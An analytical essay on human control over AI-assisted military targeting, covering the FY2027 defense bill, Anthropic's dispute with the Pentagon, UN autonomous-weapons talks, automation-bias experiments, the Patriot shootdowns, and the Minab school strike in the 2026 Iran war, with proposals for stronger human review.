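The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the defense bill on December 8 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The procurement title and the research and testing title of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) cover autonomous defenses against small drones and autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, but they have no section on human judgment over the use of force. If the Senate framework survived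 the negotiations, it must be in a later title, which is where Congress put the earlier rule on reporting waivers.

### Can the supplier set limits?

Companies that sell AI to the military may also want to limit its use. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. Claude was already in military use. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, US forces used it in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and on the first day of the war with Iran.

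Anthropic asked for a limit set beforehand by a supplier instead of a commander. The limit would have been stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons after review. A contract could also have kept the limit in place if the Pentagon later loosened the directive.

The government's argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not a company's directors, and a commander who relies on a system needs to know that its maker will not disable it during a battle. The president's June order requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that observers largely see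 the termination clause as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

However, the Pentagon could have agreed not to put Claude in autonomous weapons and still given Anthropic no way to disable it. The ban on unapproved changes also has a safety benefit, whoever is right about the rest of the dispute, because a supplier's update could alter a planner's choices after reviewers had tested the planner.

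In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

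These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that asks for limits, not whether the limits were wise. Language models have made unstable choices in simulated wars, which is a reason to keep them from selecting targets by themselves, whether a company or a general makes that decision.

### The UN talks

An international treaty could require the same controls of every country that joined it. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, but they decide by consensus, so a few objectors can stop the rest. On September 4, 2026, their experts adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which identifies the weapons under discussion but does not decide how much control people must have over them.

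The November Review Conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The legal news site Jurist reports the main positions:

- The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.
- Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already governs these weapons. In a 2024 paper, it had asked the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests.
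- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.
- The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

Russia is right that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon. But those rules do not specify when a person must exercise judgment. Sari's reading of the duty to verify, for example, leaves open whether software may check each target. Most of the governments at the conference thought that existing law was not written for automated targeting decisions, and it does seem to have a gap on when human judgment is required.

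"Meaningful human control" is no more precise than "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the ICRC's detailed recommendations matter more than the phrase. Since 2021, it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies may use them, for instance only where no civilians are present. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time and switch them off.

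The ICRC therefore relies mainly on limits set beforehand and on the power to stop an attack. It would not require a person to approve each shot at an incoming missile, but its ban on targeting people would in effect require a person's approval whenever the depot sentry aimed at someone. One argument for the ban is that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity. The ban also has a practical advantage, since inspectors can more easily check whether a weapon's target list includes people than judge whether an officer's control is meaningful.

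The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended the outcome, which the Swiss government called a "significant step forward". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that delays a ban on weapons that target people. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but any state that opposed a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

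States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many of them did this for anti-personnel mines, agreeing on a ban in 1997 after talks within the convention had produced only partial limits. The United States and Russia never joined that ban. A treaty reached in the same way could set stricter rules on human control, but it would probably not bind the countries with some of the most advanced weapons.

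## Does human approval stop bad strikes in practice?

Human approval helps only if the reviewer can recognize a bad strike and stop it. That requires enough time, information that does not come from the system proposing the strike, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing.

At the depot, a telephone would let the duty officer check the planner's proposal with the neighbors. The telephone would do little good if the commander demanded a written explanation only when the officer refused a proposal.

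A penalty for refusing can arise without anyone intending it. If the officer refuses a shot and the stranger blows up the ammunition, everyone hears about it, but the army may never learn that an approved shot killed a farmer unless it investigates. An officer who worries about blame will therefore lean toward approval.

### How much a weak check is worth

If ten reviewers split 1,000 proposed targets over 24 hours, each has 14.4 minutes per target when working without a break, or 7.2 minutes when working a 12-hour shift. Even 7.2 minutes is more than 20 times the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported spending on each suspect Lavender flagged. It is enough time to compare a photograph with a map, but probably not to order a new satellite image and wait for it.

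If 10 of every 100 proposed strikes are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of the errors, they stop three bad strikes and seven go ahead. Adding reviewers helps only if they catch errors the others miss.

| Review of 100 proposals, 10 of them wrong | Bad strikes that go ahead, on average |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviews them | 10 |
| One reviewer, who catches 30% of errors | 7 |
| Two such reviewers whose mistakes are independent | 4.9 |
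| Two such reviewers who miss the same errors | 7 |
| Seven such reviewers whose mistakes are independent | 0.8 |

Even the gain from ten bad strikes to seven disappears if the presence of a reviewer makes commanders comfortable with about 43% more proposals.

A catch rate also means little by itself. A reviewer who refused 30 of the 100 proposals at random would, on average, catch three of the ten errors and block 27 sound attacks. An army can tell whether its reviewers do better than that only if it counts the sound proposals they refuse as well as the errors they stop.

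### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it was enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong.

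When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer about 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and about 67% of the time in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% before the advice to roughly 50%, or chance level, after it.

The participants were not trained officers, and no one's life depended on their answers. They also couldn't look at the symbol again, so it was reasonable to defer to a robot that might have seen it better. The result may therefore reflect missing information as much as blind trust. But a reviewer who has only the picture on the targeting screen is in much the same position.

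In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied who is most likely to defer by having 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. In some versions of the task, participants got advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves affected whether they changed their answers, and so did their knowledge of AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make some reviewers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

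A more recent experiment tested people with relevant expertise. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases and advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with about 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The sample is small and diagnosis is not targeting, but unlike Holbrook's participants, the doctors could have worked out the right answers from the case notes. Expertise and independent information reduced the effect of the bad advice but did not prevent it.

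### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armies met this problem well before language models. The Patriot is an American air-defense system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire automatically or after an operator approves. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to base when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radar missile. The crew received no friendly identification signal from the jet, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. A Patriot radar later locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

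The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 review that the Patriot system's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software correctly identified 99.99% of friendly flights, it would still raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false.

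The crews could not pause for long, because a real missile would have reached them first. They lacked a second source that they could use to check the aircraft's identity within a minute.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States relied heavily on targeting software in the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how officers used the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It has included Claude since late 2024. Officers can ask for a list of targets of a given type, ranked by importance, and the system proposes which unit should attack and with which weapons. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

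According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or over 340 a day. Officers were supposed to review every target before ordering a strike. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that this emphasis on speed leaves "very little time for meaningful verification". In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

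Approving the target may soon be the only step a person performs. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that parts of Palantir's platform can already connect the sensor to the weapon once an operator approves a target. In trials, soldiers gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. On March 11, the New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of the US military's investigation. Between 2013 and 2016, the building was fenced off from the Revolutionary Guard navy base it had been part of. The school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled it a military target, and officers at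 US Central Command used that outdated label to create the strike coordinates.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, explains that one analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody corrected the entry.

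The Decoder reports that the satellite imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Its age alone may not explain the mistake, because a picture from 2018 already showed a soccer pitch and playground markings, according to the Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Someone who looked closely at seven-year-old imagery and had a reason to doubt the label could have recognized the school.

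Several other checks might have caught the error. US doctrine includes optional target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it. The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, but three sources told CNN that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and Bloomberg found that no one from the team reviewed the site. At 14.4 minutes per target, one person would need ten days without a break to review 1,000 targets.

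Lawyers would not necessarily have stopped the strike either. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a legal review based on the same outdated label would have missed the same mistake, which is the case in the table where a second reviewer adds nothing. Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles. A teacher who survived said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first, which would have left almost no time to reassess. But in other accounts, the principal had time to move pupils to a prayer room and telephone parents in between.

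Counts of the dead differ. In March, Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, according to The New York Times, while Amnesty International (2026) put the number at 168. The New Arab, citing Iranian state media, reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, which would make 182. In April the county prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156, including a fetus. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The Airwars count is the best supported because researchers could check each name. The prosecutor's list of dead pupils has 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports describe Minab as a girls' school.

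### Did AI play a part?

The evidence so far does not show that AI caused the strike. The false label came from a database that people maintained, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that the compound was probably on a target list that the US military had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Klare writes that the school had been added to an "AI-generated target list", but he also calls AI's role unclear in the same article, and The New York Times mentions no such list in its account of the preliminary findings.

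AI may still have made the mistake harder to catch. According to a summary in *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), Bloomberg reported in September that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. If so, they trusted the absence of a warning, a form of automation bias that the experiments above did not test. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software caused the strike. It has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines intelligence for errors that human reviewers missed, which is a sensible improvement whether or not the old version was to blame.

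CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If the targeting platform displayed warnings and officials bypassed them, the problem was too little attention to the software rather than too much faith in it. Both accounts could be true of different people or programs, and only the full investigation could settle the question.

Speed is a more plausible link. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut staff work on target lists from hours to minutes. A slower campaign would have given reviewers more time for each target. But the school had been visible from space for about a decade, so the military had years to correct its records before the campaign began. Erfan's article describes outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as failures that compounded one another, although its headline says the Pentagon blamed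 AI.

The Pentagon had published no findings by September, although officials told Bloomberg that its report had been nearly complete for months. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders had also held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. Without such reviews, officers cannot learn how many errors they miss.

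### The case for human reviewers

Human approval failed to stop the strike on the school in Minab, but an autonomous weapon with the same database would have attacked the same building. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers would have taken it off the target list had they known it was a school. People had the authority to prevent the strike but lacked the analyst's note.

Human judgment has also prevented disasters. In 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was right, and he had background knowledge that the software did not use. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date, which could discourage other officers from acting as he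 did.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (October 2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, defends human control with a story about his own mistake. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon in the Afghan mountains, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

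He thinks AI might have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But in close combat on the ground, he wants machines to inform the decision, not make it. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks software cannot read intent and context as soldiers can.

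His story supports part of this. It shows why a commander could benefit from a machine that challenges a false consensus, and it shows a person taking responsibility in a way no machine can. It is weaker evidence that people judge better than machines, since Ramos had experienced soldiers, several sources and full authority, and still chose wrongly. One firefight also doesn't establish that software can never learn to interpret what is happening on a street.

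Old accuracy figures give some support for keeping people involved. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Software has improved a lot since then, so the gap may have closed or reversed. A human reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still be useful if the two make different mistakes.

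### Strengthening the check

An army could require a minimum review time for each target. At 30 minutes each, ten reviewers working around the clock could approve at most 480 targets a day instead of 1,000, so the rule would also limit the number of strikes. The delay has to depend on the type of target, because waiting 30 minutes is reasonable for a building that has been on a list for years but would be fatal for a Patriot crew facing a real missile. Reviewers also need new information to examine during the delay. Half an hour with the Minab entry alone would have changed nothing, but Albergotti notes that the school appeared in Iranian business listings, which a reviewer could have searched in minutes.

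A stronger rule would require someone to confirm a fixed site's current use from a recent source outside the target database before a weapon is released against it. If this check caught half of the seven errors that ordinary reviewers miss, the number of bad strikes would fall to 3.5 per 100 proposals. Some targeting experts want software to do part of this work by comparing each target with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This would probably have helped at Minab, provided reviewers did not treat the absence of a mismatch as proof that a target was lawful.

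The rule should be a constraint that nobody in the targeting cell can dismiss with a click. The warnings CNN described worked like a small penalty in a planner's score, which officers in a hurry could decide to accept. Such a constraint would be harder to ignore, though staff facing hundreds of blocked targets might confirm them without looking.

Requiring a person and a machine to agree would also block many strikes on real military targets. At the 2024 accuracy rates, a person alone would wrongly approve 16% of civilian objects. If both had to approve, they would wrongly approve 6.4%, but they would also approve only about half of the real military targets. These estimates assume that the same rates apply to military and civilian objects and that the person and the machine make independent mistakes. Commanders will resist losing so many targets, which is one reason such rules tend to weaken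 in wartime.

Reviewers could record their own answer before seeing the machine's, then name the evidence that supports their final decision. Holbrook's participants did answer first, but they still reversed their answer in most cases where the robot disagreed. A recorded first answer is therefore more useful if a disagreement automatically sends the target to someone else instead of back to the same person. Written reasons also let investigators see what each reviewer relied on. They can turn into copied phrases within days, so supervisors have to read a sample and compare it with what was later found at the site.

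An army can also measure its reviewers by mixing test cases with known errors into realistic exercises, and recording both the errors they catch and the valid targets they refuse. Running such tests in a live queue would be dangerous, because a missed test case could become a real strike. From the exercise results, commanders would know roughly how many targets a team can review in a day before it starts missing more errors, and could set the pace of the campaign accordingly. None of this will work for long if reviewers have to justify refusals but never approvals. Commanders could ask for reasons for both and investigate a random sample of approved strikes, including those that drew no complaints.
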